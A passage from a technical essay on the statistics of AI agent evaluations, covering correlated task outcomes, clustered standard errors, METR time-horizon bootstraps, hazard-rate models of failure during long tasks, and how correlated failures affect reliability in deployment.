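The two bounds differ because the design effect describes the variance of the number of failures, while the zero-failure rule depends only on the probability that there are none. An agent with a failure rate of 3.6% should fail about 11 of the 300 tasks. The design effect treats the 300 results as 81 independent outcomes, of which about three should be failures, and the chance of none is 5%. In the beta-binomial model, the 11 failures would typically be spread over four or five families, and the chance of no failures is only 0.9%. A perfect score is therefore stronger evidence against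 a 3.6% failure rate under the beta-binomial model.

A correlation of 0.3 can also arise in other ways, which give different bounds:

| How outcomes within a family are related | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Independent (correlation 0) | 1.0% |
| In 30% of families all ten tasks share one outcome; in the rest they are independent | 1.4% |
| Beta-binomial model | 2.3% |
| The agent fails about a third of tasks in a few families and never fails elsewhere | 3.1% |
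| Design effect | 3.6% |

The 3.1% bound is the highest possible at this correlation if each family has its own failure rate and its tasks are otherwise independent. The design effect is therefore a safe approximation in this example, though it requires more evidence than necessary.

The evaluator has to assume the correlation as well as the pattern. Estimating a correlation means checking whether failures cluster in certain families, which is impossible when there are no failures. The same perfect score therefore supports very different claims:

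| Assumed correlation | Effective sample size | Bound by design effect | Bound by beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 0.3 | 81 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| 0.6 | 47 | 6.2% | 4.1% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% | 9.5% |

An evaluator could use the correlation measured in weaker agents that failed some of the same tasks. But those failures may have had different causes, so the claim should also include the bound for a higher correlation. The last row, which counts each family as one test, is the most cautious choice.

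Even a small correlation between test outcomes can leave a test set too small to support a claim. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts that try to make a model produce harmful output, is large enough to support a 1% limit on the rate of harmful responses. Supporting that limit takes 299 approximately independent trials without a harmful response. A design effect of 1.74 would reduce the 520 prompts to an effective 299. If the prompts came in groups of ten, a correlation of just over 0.08 within groups would produce that design effect.

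Supporting a claim of high reliability takes far fewer tasks when they come from new families than when they are added to existing ones. Under the beta-binomial model with a correlation of 0.3, the agent would need to pass all ten tasks in each of 70 families, or 700 tasks, to support a claim of 99% reliability. With only 30 families, it would need to pass about 130 tasks in each, nearly 4,000 in total. If every task came from a different family, 299 would be enough.

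### Clustered standard errors

When an agent fails some of the tests, the evaluator can estimate from the data how related the outcomes are. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. The evaluator subtracts the overall average from each score, adds up the differences within each family, and squares each family's total. The standard error is the square root of the sum of these squares, divided by the number of tasks.

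Suppose an agent fails 15 of 300 tasks, and the failures fall in three families of ten, with five in each. Its average score is 0.95, so each success is 0.05 above the average and each failure is 0.95 below it. A family with five failures has a total of −4.5, and each of the other 27 families has a total of 0.5. The standard error is

√(3 × 4.5² + 27 × 0.5²) / 300 = 2.7%

The ordinary formula gives 1.3%. It would give the same answer wherever the 15 failures fell.

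Miller compared the two formulas using results from Anthropic's models. Two of the tests, DROP and RACE-H, ask several questions about each text, and MGSM contains the same mathematics problems in ten languages. The last column follows from Miller's ratios:

| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | How often an ordinary 95% interval would be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
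| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 48% |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 93% |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 70% |

The MGSM ratio gives a design effect of 1.88², or 3.5, which implies a correlation of 0.28 between versions of the same problem. The correlation of 0.3 used in the 300-task example is therefore realistic for closely related tasks, but correlations can be much higher. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions based on each rule. The average correlation within a rule is about 0.9, so the roughly 5,000 questions provide about as much information as 130 independent ones. For a model that scores 75%, accounting for this correlation raises the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

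Miller also warns against pooling repeated answers to the same question as if they were independent. If a model's success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, asking each question six times instead of once reduces the variance of the average by 5/9. Six answers to one question therefore count as 2.25 independent answers, and further repetition can't raise that number above three. If success probabilities were spread the same way across METR's suite, six runs on each of 228 tasks would count as about 513 independent runs instead of 1,368, before allowing for task families.

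Miller advises against switching off the randomness in a model's answers to get steadier scores, because this can turn variation that repeated runs would average out into variation between questions, which they can't reduce. If the model's chance of being right on true-or-false questions is again spread evenly, six runs per question with randomness give each question's score a variance of 1/12 + 1/36 = 1/9. Without randomness, every run gives the same answer and the variance is 1/4, so the standard error is 1.5 times as large. Switching off randomness can also change the average score.

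*evalci* (2026), a Python library for analysing test results, calculates clustered standard errors, so evaluators no longer have to program the calculation themselves. But like ordinary standard errors, clustered ones are zero if an agent passes every test.

### METR's bootstrap and family weights

A time horizon comes from a fitted curve, so METR uses a bootstrap instead of clustered standard errors. For each AI model, METR repeats these steps thousands of times:

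1. Draw task families at random from the suite, as many as it contains, allowing repeats.
2. Within each family drawn, draw tasks in the same way.
3. Within each task drawn, draw runs in the same way.
4. Recalculate the weights, fit the curve and record the horizon.

The confidence interval is the middle 95% of the recorded horizons. Drawing whole families keeps related tasks together. Each of the 79 families is missing from about 37% of the samples, so the interval will be wide if the estimate depends heavily on one family. If METR drew runs without regard to their task or family, nearly every sample would contain some runs from every large family, and the intervals would be much narrower.

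The design effect also offers a way to judge METR's family weights, which are 1/√*m* for each task in a family of *m*. To estimate an average as precisely as possible, each task's weight should be proportional to 1/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*). With no correlation all tasks should count equally, and with perfect correlation all families should. METR's weights match this formula if

*r* = 1 / (√*m* + 1)

which is 0.33 for families of four and 0.2 for families of 16. The weights are therefore reasonable for moderate correlations, but METR did not derive them from measured ones.

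Weights also change what the average measures. Suppose an agent fails every task in a family of 16 and passes four unrelated tasks. Its success rate is 20% if tasks are weighted equally, 80% if families are weighted equally, and 50% under METR's weights. Nguyen and Fithian point out that equal task weights give the success rate for a task drawn at random, while equal family weights give the rate for a task from a family drawn at random. A company that samples its own jobs should usually weight them by how often they occur and account for the correlation in the interval instead. The choice matters little for time horizons, where METR found that removing the weights changed its results by less than 10%.

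Similarity within families is also why METR, like Nguyen and Fithian, held out whole families when testing its success curves. If a flexible curve is fitted to eight oxDNA debugging tasks, among others, and tested on two similar ones, it may predict those two well even if it predicts poorly for other software. For the same reason, Nguyen and Fithian treat the 79 families, not the thousands of runs, as the units when they calculate confidence intervals for the difference between two curves' scores.

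### Where the bootstrap fails

A bootstrap over families is unreliable when there are few of them. If family averages follow a normal distribution, a bootstrap interval from 79 families is about 2% too narrow, but one from five families is about 37% too narrow.

Correlation within task families matters for very high reliability levels because METR's 66 single-step tasks, the only ones shorter than a minute, come from five families, according to Kwa and colleagues. If the families are about the same size and the correlation within them is 0.3, the 66 tasks provide about as much information as 14 independent ones. If an agent passed all of them, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be about 19% using the design effect, or 12% using the beta-binomial model. The 99% horizon of 19 seconds calculated earlier for Claude Opus 4.6 is within the range of these tasks' lengths, so the suite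 provides very little direct evidence for it.

When there are no failures, the bootstrap interval has no width, even if whole families are drawn. When only one family fails, the interval is still too narrow. Suppose an agent fails everything in one of 79 equally large families and passes everything else. Its failure rate is 1.3%, and the upper end of the 95% bootstrap interval is 3.8%, because the failing family rarely appears more than three times in a sample. The exact Clopper-Pearson method, applied to one failure in 79 independent families, gives an upper end of 6.9%.

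Resampling also can't add kinds of task that the suite lacks. Kwa and colleagues report that none of their tasks required a mouse or cooperation with others, and that very few heavily penalized a single mistake. They rated the tasks of a minute or more on 16 features that make real work messier, such as limited resources or a changing environment. The average task had 3.2 of these features and none had more than eight, whereas they estimate that writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. Each extra feature lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points, after allowing for the length of the task. If a company's work has three more of these features than the average task, this implies a success rate about 24 points lower. METR's interval doesn't include this difference, because it covers only how the result might vary with new tasks of the same kinds.

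### How thin the data are for long tasks

The interval given earlier for the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 came from METR's first suite. It runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so its upper end is 11 times its lower end. When METR enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, the interval became 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes, a ratio of about four. A 34% increase in independent tasks would normally narrow an interval by about 14%. This one narrowed by 40% on a logarithmic scale, probably because METR more than doubled the number of tasks that take eight hours or more, from 14 to 31.

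*How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post on LessWrong by shash42, criticised readers for drawing large conclusions from very few tasks. During 2025 the horizons of the leading models rose from about one hour to four, but the first suite contained only 14 tasks in that range. Even if all 14 were independent, the measured success rate of a model with a true rate of 50% on them would have a margin of error of about 26 percentage points. The post also argued that developers could raise their models' horizons, even unintentionally, by training on the subjects of these tasks, because descriptions of the tasks were public.

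A few related tasks can strongly affect an agent's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% horizon was 59 minutes, succeeded on about 60% of tasks of one to two hours but on none of two to four hours. The post says the longer range had only six tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests, and suggests that Anthropic had avoided training the model in that field. An agent with a 40% chance of success on each task would fail all six about 5% of the time if the outcomes were independent, but 60% of the time if all six depended on one skill that it had a 40% chance of having.

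In the comments, a METR employee showed that a different success curve produced the same exponential trend in horizons. Another reader estimated each horizon only from tasks of similar length and found somewhat wider intervals but a similar trend. A co-author of METR's original paper agreed that the limited number and range of tasks was one of the main reasons people overrate or misinterpret time horizons. The criticism therefore applies more strongly to individual horizons and small differences between models than to the long-term trend.

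### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

The trend is more certain than the individual horizons partly because the errors in the horizon estimates are shared across models. Kwa and colleagues explain that if a suite contains tasks that are unusually easy for their length, every model's estimated horizon will be too long. Much of that error cancels when an evaluator compares two models.

For average scores, the standard error of the difference between agents A and B is

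√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2*c* × SE_A × SE_B)

where *c* is the correlation between their scores on the same tasks. In METR's first suite, the average correlation between models was about 0.73. If each agent's average has a standard error of 3 percentage points, the difference has a standard error of 2.2 points. An evaluator who gave the agents separate sets of tasks would get 4.2. When the two standard errors are equal, the difference is more precise than either average if the correlation is above 0.5.

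When success rates are near 100%, counting the tasks on which the agents disagree is simpler. Suppose Agent A fails 10 of 500 independent tasks and Agent B fails 20, including nine that Agent A also fails. The ordinary confidence intervals for their success rates overlap. But the agents disagree on 12 tasks, and Agent B fails 11 of them. If the agents were equally reliable, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least this uneven would occur only 0.6% of the time. The evaluator can therefore be fairly confident that Agent A is better without knowing whether its true success rate is 97% or 99%. The comparison is also less sensitive to broken tasks, since a task whose test rejects all correct work counts as a failure for both agents and doesn't affect the difference.

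METR used paired comparisons when it moved its tests to new software. On the old suite, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of 94 minutes (interval 49 to 171) with the old software and 78 minutes (39 to 150) with the new. These intervals overlap almost completely, but when METR compared o3's scores task by task, the old software gave significantly higher scores. The horizon intervals allow for a different selection of tasks, whereas METR ran the same tasks on both versions.

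Related tasks can still make a paired comparison look too certain. If the 11 tasks that only Agent B fails all belong to one family, those failures may have a single cause. Miller's clustered formula also works here if you replace each task's score with the difference between the two agents' scores. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculated design effects for such differences in nine pairs of models with neighbouring ranks on MMLU-Pro, which has 14 subjects averaging about 859 questions each. The median correlation within a subject was only 0.001, but because the subjects are so large, this still gave a design effect of 1.88. For one pair it was 31.5, because most of the gap between the two models came from a few subjects, so their overall gap is a poor guide to how they compare in the others.

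## Whether the risk of failure stays constant during a task

Evaluators can measure an agent's 50% horizon much more accurately than its 99% horizon. If the risk of failure accumulated during a task according to a known law, they could calculate the 99% horizon from the 50% one instead of testing the agent on hundreds of extra tasks.

Such a law describes the hazard, which is the rate at which an agent fails at a given point in a task if it hasn't failed already. Analysts usually measure it per minute of human time, so "30 minutes into a task" means the point a person would reach after 30 minutes. The hazard declines during the task if the agent makes most of its mistakes while working out what the task requires, and rises if the agent gradually loses track of its earlier work.

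The Weibull curve covers all of these cases with a single number, *k*. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1, declines if *k* is lower and rises if it is higher. For an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours, the curve gives these results:

| Hazard | *k* | Success on 24-minute tasks | Success on 8-hour tasks | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declining | 0.6 | 84% | 35% | 12 seconds |
| Constant | 1 | 93% | 25% | 3.5 minutes |
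| Rising | 2 | 99.3% | 6% | 29 minutes |

If two agents have the same 50% horizon, a user who needs 99% reliability is better off with the one whose risk of failure rises during the task than with one whose risk stays constant, because fewer of its failures happen early.

### Ord's half-life

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed the simplest law, that each agent has a roughly constant hazard. Its 50% horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive material, and doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a four-hour half-life succeeds on 50% of four-hour tasks, 25% of eight-hour tasks and 12.5% of 12-hour tasks.

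The hazard would be constant if a task consisted of many small steps, the agent had to get every step right, and each minute a human would need for the work carried the same risk. The agent's chance of completing all the work would then be the same whether it was described as one 60-minute task or six 10-minute tasks. A constant hazard also explains why an agent that can do a day's work may be unable to do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both.

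Under this law, the 99% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon:

ln(0.99) / ln(0.5) = 0.0145, or about 1/69

The 99.9% horizon is about 1/693 of the 50% horizon, and each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by about ten. Ord also calculated how much later the 99% horizon would reach a given length than the 50% horizon. The required 69-fold increase is 6.1 doublings, which would take about three and a half years at the seven-month doubling time that METR had reported. Ord rounds this to four years.

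Ord compared the exponential curve with METR's published charts by eye and judged that it fitted about as well as the logistic curve, which has one more parameter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 0.25 times its 50% horizon. A constant hazard predicts 0.32, and Ord considered the difference within the margin of error. Ord called the evidence suggestive and asked for a formal test.

The human results already fitted a constant hazard less well. METR's human testers succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks and still on more than 20% of 12-hour tasks. A constant hazard would predict about 0.4% at 12 hours, which is eight half-lives, rather than the 6.25% Ord gives. People may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or the pattern may come from combining testers of different ability.

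### The case for a declining hazard

Ord changed his mind in February 2026. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. Ord was convinced because the estimate of *k* was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a more flexible curve always fits at least as well as a simpler one.

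Ord puts most agents at a *k* of about 0.6, while Zhao gives Hamilton's range for the best models as 0.6 to 0.9. With a *k* of 0.6, the hazard falls by about a quarter each time the agent gets twice as far into a task. For humans, *k* was about 0.37, so their hazard fell by about a third with each doubling. Newer models had a lower hazard throughout the task, but *k* hardly changed over the years.

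Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a *k* closer to the human value, because its 50% horizon was very long but its 80% horizon was only average. He was puzzled that its estimated *k* was similar to that of other agents, and suggested that there may be too little data on any one model.

Hamilton also found that the logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull curve. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible in advance, but he reports that the 99% horizons it gives are one-twentieth as long as the logistic ones. He therefore calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". The gap is smaller for Claude Opus 4.6, whose logistic 99% horizon is only about two and a half times as long as its Weibull one.

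### How constant hazards can look like a declining one

All of these fits compare tasks of different lengths, so they can show a declining hazard even if the hazard stays constant within each task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

Suppose half of the tasks at every length are easy and half are hard. The agent has a 10% chance of failing in each hour of an easy task and a 50% chance in each hour of a hard one.

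| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on all tasks | Apparent chance of failure in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 25% | 53% | 24% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 12.5% | 43% | 19% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 6% | 36% | 16% |

An analyst who sees only the combined success rates would calculate the last column by comparing each length with the one before. For example, the drop from 70% to 53% is a loss of 24% of the successes. Because the agent fails most of the long hard tasks, easy tasks make up a growing share of its successes, from 64% at one hour to 91% at four hours. This shift makes the agent seem to become safer as a task goes on.

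Zhao shows that this problem affects every curve of the kind METR publishes. In Zhao's model, each task has its own difficulty factor, which multiplies the agent's hazard throughout the task. The factors have the same distribution at every task length. A logistic success curve with slope *b* can then come from tasks with any *k* of *b* or higher, but not from tasks with a lower *k*.

The slope for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 0.6. The same success curve could come from a hazard within each task that declines with a *k* of 0.6, stays constant, or rises with a *k* of 2. More data of this kind wouldn't distinguish these cases, because even a perfectly measured curve sets only a lower limit on *k*. A Weibull fit has the same limitation. When Zhao simulated an agent with a constant hazard on tasks of varying difficulty, the fitted *k* was 0.53, lower than the value that had convinced Ord.

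A steep curve is more informative, because in this model a slope above 1 means the hazard within tasks must rise. The slope is above 1 when the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. In METR's older data, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 had slopes of 1.07 and 1.11.

### What a second run of the same task adds

Repeated runs can distinguish differences in risk between tasks from changes in risk during a task. Suppose an agent attempts the same one-hour task twice. If its hazard is constant, it is as likely to succeed in both runs as in a single run of a similar two-hour task, because the total risk is the same.

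In the two-group example, the agent succeeds in both runs on 81% of easy one-hour tasks (0.9²) and 25% of hard ones (0.5²). The average is 53%, the same as its success rate for single runs of two-hour tasks. This match shows that the hazard is constant, even though it seems to decline when the success curve is viewed alone.

If the hazard rises, the second hour of a task is riskier than the first, so a two-hour task is harder than two one-hour runs. The single-run success rate then falls to 53% before the task length has doubled. If the hazard declines, it takes more than a doubling. Zhao's test therefore asks how many times longer a task has to be before single-run success falls to the rate at which two runs both succeed. For a Weibull hazard, the answer is

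length ratio = 2^(1/*k*)

The ratio is 2 if the hazard is constant, 1.4 if *k* is 2 and 3.2 if *k* is 0.6. Even without the Weibull assumption, a ratio below 2 is evidence against a hazard that is constant or declines on average.

Merlet Echavarría's four-run horizons also suggest that the hazard rises during a task. They are about 2.4 times shorter than the usual 50% horizons. In Zhao's model, they would be four times shorter if the hazard were constant, and a smaller factor implies a rising hazard. However, this result comes from the same METR data, so it isn't independent confirmation.

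### Zhao's results on METR's data

Zhao applied the test to METR's two public releases of individual runs, one from the older suite (41,629 runs) and one from Time Horizon 1.1. The releases share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs, so the two sets of results are not independent. Zhao resampled whole task families 1,000 times to get confidence intervals.

Zhao found no evidence of a declining hazard. The main analysis covers more than 600 combinations of an AI model with a selection of tasks or a way of weighting them, and none has a 95% interval for the length ratio entirely above 2. Many of the intervals include 2, however, so the analysis doesn't rule out a declining hazard.

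For the leading models, defined as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, the estimates point to a rising hazard. The table uses only pairs of runs from different batches, so that a server fault during one batch can't make both runs fail. It converts Zhao's estimates to length ratios, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Model | Older release | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.30 (1.15 to 1.70) | None given |
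| o3 | 1.31 (1.13 to 1.70) | 1.38 (1.16 to 1.84) |
| GPT-5 | 1.23 (1.09 to 1.45) | 1.36 (1.17 to 1.76) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.35 (1.12 to 1.73) | Too few pairs |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 1.18 (1.02 to 1.52) | Too few pairs |
| Claude Opus 4 | None given | 1.59 (1.29 to 2.28) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | None given | 1.43 (1.21 to 1.95) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None given | 1.48 (1.21 to 2.07) |

All five intervals in the older release are below 2, as are three of the five in Time Horizon 1.1. When Zhao used all pairs of runs in the newer release, the intervals for nine of the ten leading models were below 2.

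But that result depends on where the human times came from. With only the tasks that people had completed while timed, none of the ten intervals was entirely below 2. The same was true of the six intervals available with only the tasks whose times experts had estimated. Smaller sets of tasks give wider intervals, which explains part of the change, but the ratios also moved closer to the value for a constant hazard. Across leading and weaker models, the median ratio was 1.58 with all tasks, 1.72 with measured times and 1.97 with estimated times, although the last figure covers only 13 of the 20 models. Zhao suggests that the mix of tasks or errors in the human times could explain the difference, but could not identify the cause.

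### The assumptions behind the test

The test requires runs of the same task to be independent once the task's difficulty is fixed. If something else makes runs succeed or fail together, the agent's hazard seems to rise when it doesn't. Zhao calculated that, to explain a leading model's result, this extra correlation would have to be between 0.26 and 0.65 in Time Horizon 1.1 and between 0.57 and 0.77 in the older release, depending on the model.

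For the leading models, comparing pairs within and between batches gave an extra correlation of −0.11 (interval −0.35 to 0.07) in the newer release and 0.17 (interval −0.43 to 0.82) in the older one. The older release's interval is too wide to exclude the problem, so the results from different batches matter most there. Even those results would be misleading if some cause affected several batches, or if METR had rerun tasks because of how earlier runs turned out.

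The test also assumes that a long task behaves like a short one continued. METR never observed the same task at two lengths, and its one-minute tasks may require quite different skills from its eight-hour tasks. Without this assumption, a ratio below 2 means only that the difficulty of tasks for agents grows faster than in proportion to human time. An eight-hour research task might be more than eight times as risky as a one-hour bug fix because research is harder, even if the hazard stays constant during each task. Zhao says METR's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

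Zhao also assumes that difficulty varies equally at all task lengths and that the success curve is logistic. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes gives reason to doubt the logistic shape, although it matters less for the strongest models. When Zhao replaced the logistic curve with one that could take any declining shape, every interval included a constant hazard.

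Random errors in the human times probably have the opposite effect, because they stretch the apparent length ratio and so hide a rising hazard. When Zhao applied the SIMEX correction, the estimate for every leading model moved further from 2. The correction can go too far if the errors are of a kind that doesn't stretch the ratio.

Zhao's preprint has a single author and discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation, wrote and checked the code, and drafted and revised the text. Zhao mainly used Anthropic's Claude, with DeepSeek and OpenAI's Codex for review, and reports having personally checked the proofs and results. Readers can verify the central argument with a small example like the one above, but the estimates from METR's data depend on code with many steps, so an independent replication would be useful.

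The argument that a success curve can't establish a declining hazard is therefore much stronger than the evidence that hazards rise.

### Experiments that change the length of one task

Researchers can avoid most of these assumptions with a task they can lengthen without making any step harder. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers supplied the plan and the knowledge, so any failure had to come from carrying out the steps.

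Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet without written reasoning, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have had about a 50% chance of completing 69 turns without one. The risk of a first mistake must therefore have risen after the first turn.

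Sinha and colleagues then replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors a model's history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. This was also true of larger models. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that the models continue the pattern of mistakes because their training rewards predicting a likely continuation.

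Self-conditioning does not by itself show that the hazard rises. The hazard covers only runs that haven't failed yet, and in this task a run fails at its first mistake, so only the results with an error-free history are relevant. In those results, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, but models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. Self-conditioning matters more in work where an agent can still fix a mistake, because one small error makes further errors likely before the run has failed.

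Earlier errors did not affect Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every previous answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a reasoning model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 did 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's hazard per step were constant, it could do only 98 steps with 99% reliability, but if *k* were 2, it could do about 460. The researchers note that success on this artificial task is necessary but not sufficient for success on long real tasks, which involve many possible actions and more than one correct plan.

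Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, found a steeper decline. They tested leading models on repetitive work such as replacing letters by a rule and adding integers. A constant error rate would make the chance of a perfect answer fall exponentially with its length. Instead, accuracy collapsed around a certain length. They describe the chance of getting all *N* steps right as

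exp(−*β*₀ × *N* × *α*^(*N* − 1))

where *β*₀ is the initial error rate and *α* is how quickly errors accumulate. If *β*₀ is 0.001 and *α* is 1.02, for example, the success rate is 88% for 50 steps, 49% for 100 and 6% for 150. The longest sequence with 99% reliability is 8 steps. A constant hazard with the same 50% point would allow only one step.

The pattern differs between tasks, however. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared three formulas on 10,664 runs of various lengths: a constant hazard, a sharp drop in success at a critical length, and a straight-line fall in success. The constant hazard fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of a model and a type of task. In the other eight, strong models were almost perfect up to a critical length and then became much less accurate. None of the three formulas has a declining hazard, so the comparison can't rule one out. The type of task affected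 the speed of decline almost as much as the choice of model did.

Scoring each part of a task separately can show what goes wrong. Serval's *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) did this for three parts of a long, easy task: recognising duplicates, local processing and keeping a count. Some additions to the model's input badly disrupted the count but affected local processing much less. Once the count was wrong, the model kept working from the wrong value, so an evaluator who scored only the running count could mistake a single error for a long series of failures.

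Serval then put the exact current count before every message, and the model made no counting errors under a disruption that otherwise caused them. Text of the same length without the count worked less well, and giving the count only once did not reliably prevent errors. In this case, the hazard depended on how the software around the model presented the model's progress. But the experimenter supplied the correct count, and a real agent would need another source for it.

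More realistic tasks are harder to lengthen. *Beyond pass@1* tested ten open-source models on 396 tasks, split equally into four ranges by how long they take a human, from under five minutes to over two hours. The score, which gives partial credit for completed parts of a task, fell from 0.90 in the shortest range to 0.44 in the longest for software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document processing. An extra hour of human time evidently adds much more risk in some kinds of work than in others. The study used different tasks in each range, so, like METR's data, it can't show how the hazard changes within a task.

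### What depends on the answer

*Three hazards under one horizon*, an October 2026 preprint by Pranay Mahendrakar that Zhao cites, argues that a constant hazard, steps that become less accurate and a logistic curve each describe a different level of the same data. Choosing between them hardly affects the trend in 50% horizons but affects every forecast at high reliability. For example, if an agent's 50% horizon is four hours and all horizons double every four months, its successors would reach a four-hour 99% horizon after about 12 months with *k* = 2 for the success curve, two years with *k* = 1, and almost three and a half years with *k* = 0.6.

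These forecasts depend on the shape of the success curve over all tasks. For a user who delegates random tasks like those in the test, it makes no difference whether that shape comes from changes in the hazard within tasks or from a mixture of easy and hard tasks. For example, finding that the hazard rises within tasks would not lengthen the 99% horizon for these tasks.

The difference between easy and hard tasks would matter to a company with one particular kind of job. In the two-group example, the 99% horizon is 1.5 minutes for random tasks, but 5.7 minutes for easy ones and 52 seconds for hard ones. Mahendrakar recommends that evaluators run each task repeatedly and publish how success rates are distributed across tasks, which would help a company see such differences.

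The direction of the hazard also affects whether to divide a job into parts. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of runs of a one-hour job, and the company can divide it into three 20-minute parts that each begin with a fresh run. If the hazard starts again from the beginning in each part, the results are:

| Hazard within the job | *k* | Longest part with 99% reliability | Chance that all three 20-minute parts succeed |
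|---|---|---|---|
| Declining | 0.6 | 1.2 minutes | 85% |
| Constant | 1 | 5.7 minutes | 90% |
| Rising | 2 | 19 minutes | 97% |

Splitting a task into separate runs improves reliability if the risk of failure rises during a run, but reduces it if the risk falls, because each new run then starts with another high-risk period.

To find out which case applies, Zhao proposes running the same task at several lengths, where each shorter version is the beginning of the longer ones. For the one-hour job, a half-hour version would have a success rate of 94.9% with a constant hazard and 97.4% with a *k* of 2. If the company already knew the one-hour success rate accurately, it would need nearly 400 independent runs to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A harder job would require fewer runs. If the agent completes the full-length job only half the time,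 the half-length success rates are 71% and 84%, and about 60 runs are enough. The company would still have to assume that the hazard follows the same pattern in jobs the agent almost always completes.

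## Applying the estimate to many tasks at once

An agent that succeeds on 99% of tasks and does 1,000 tasks a month averages 10 failures a month. If the outcomes are independent, 95% of months have 15 or fewer failures, but a correlation of only 0.01 between outcomes in the same month raises the 95th percentile to about 31.

A correlation of 0.01 means that when one task fails, the chance that another task in the same month also fails rises from 1% to 2%. This small increase adds up because each task is correlated with 999 others. It multiplies the variance by a design effect of 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11, so the standard deviation rises from 3.1 failures a month to 10.4.

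The average number of failures doesn't show whether tasks fail independently, because the average of a total is the sum of the averages even when outcomes are correlated. Suppose an agent averages 10 failures a month and the team has time to repair 15. The team will fall behind in about 5% of months if the tasks are independent, but in about 22% if their outcomes have a correlation of 0.01.

The correlation within a month comes from whatever the month's tasks share, such as a server, a document template or a software update. The company can't estimate this correlation from a test suite, because outcomes there are related for other reasons, such as similarity between tasks in the same family.

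A single percentile can also mislead. The 31 failures come from a beta-binomial model, in which the failure rate varies smoothly from month to month. The same mean and correlation would result if the agent failed on about 0.86% of tasks in most months and on 8% in one month out of 50:

| Failures per 1,000 tasks | Independent | Rate varies smoothly | One bad month in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 10 | 10 |
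| 95th percentile | 15 | 31 | 14 |
| 99th percentile | 18 | About 47 | About 80 |

In the last column, the 95th percentile is lower than for independent tasks because the bad months are too rare to affect it. In the extreme case, the agent fails all 1,000 tasks in one month out of 100 and none in the others, so the 95th percentile is zero. A company should therefore look at a higher percentile too, and consider separately what could make most of its tasks fail at once.

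### Chains of tasks and second checks

Related outcomes help when a job consists of many tasks that must all succeed, but they hurt when a second agent is supposed to catch the first one's failures. The table assumes that every agent fails on 1% of tasks:

| Correlation | All 100 tasks in a chain succeed | Two agents fail on the same task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 0.02% |
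| 0.1 | 79% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 99% | 1% |

Suppose a company runs 100 chains of 100 tasks, and each task has a 1% chance of failing. It should expect 100 failed tasks in total, whether or not the failures are correlated. If the failures are independent, about 63 chains will contain at least one failed task. If they are fully correlated within each chain, on average every task will fail in one chain and the other 99 chains will succeed.

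A company that wants 95% of its 100-task chains to succeed, and can't count on task outcomes being correlated, needs a failure rate of about 0.05% per task (0.95^(1/100) is 99.95%). It could try to reach that rate by adding a second agent to check the work, but when two agents each fail 1% of the time, their combined failure rate is 0.01% only if they fail independently.

### Common causes and the beta factor

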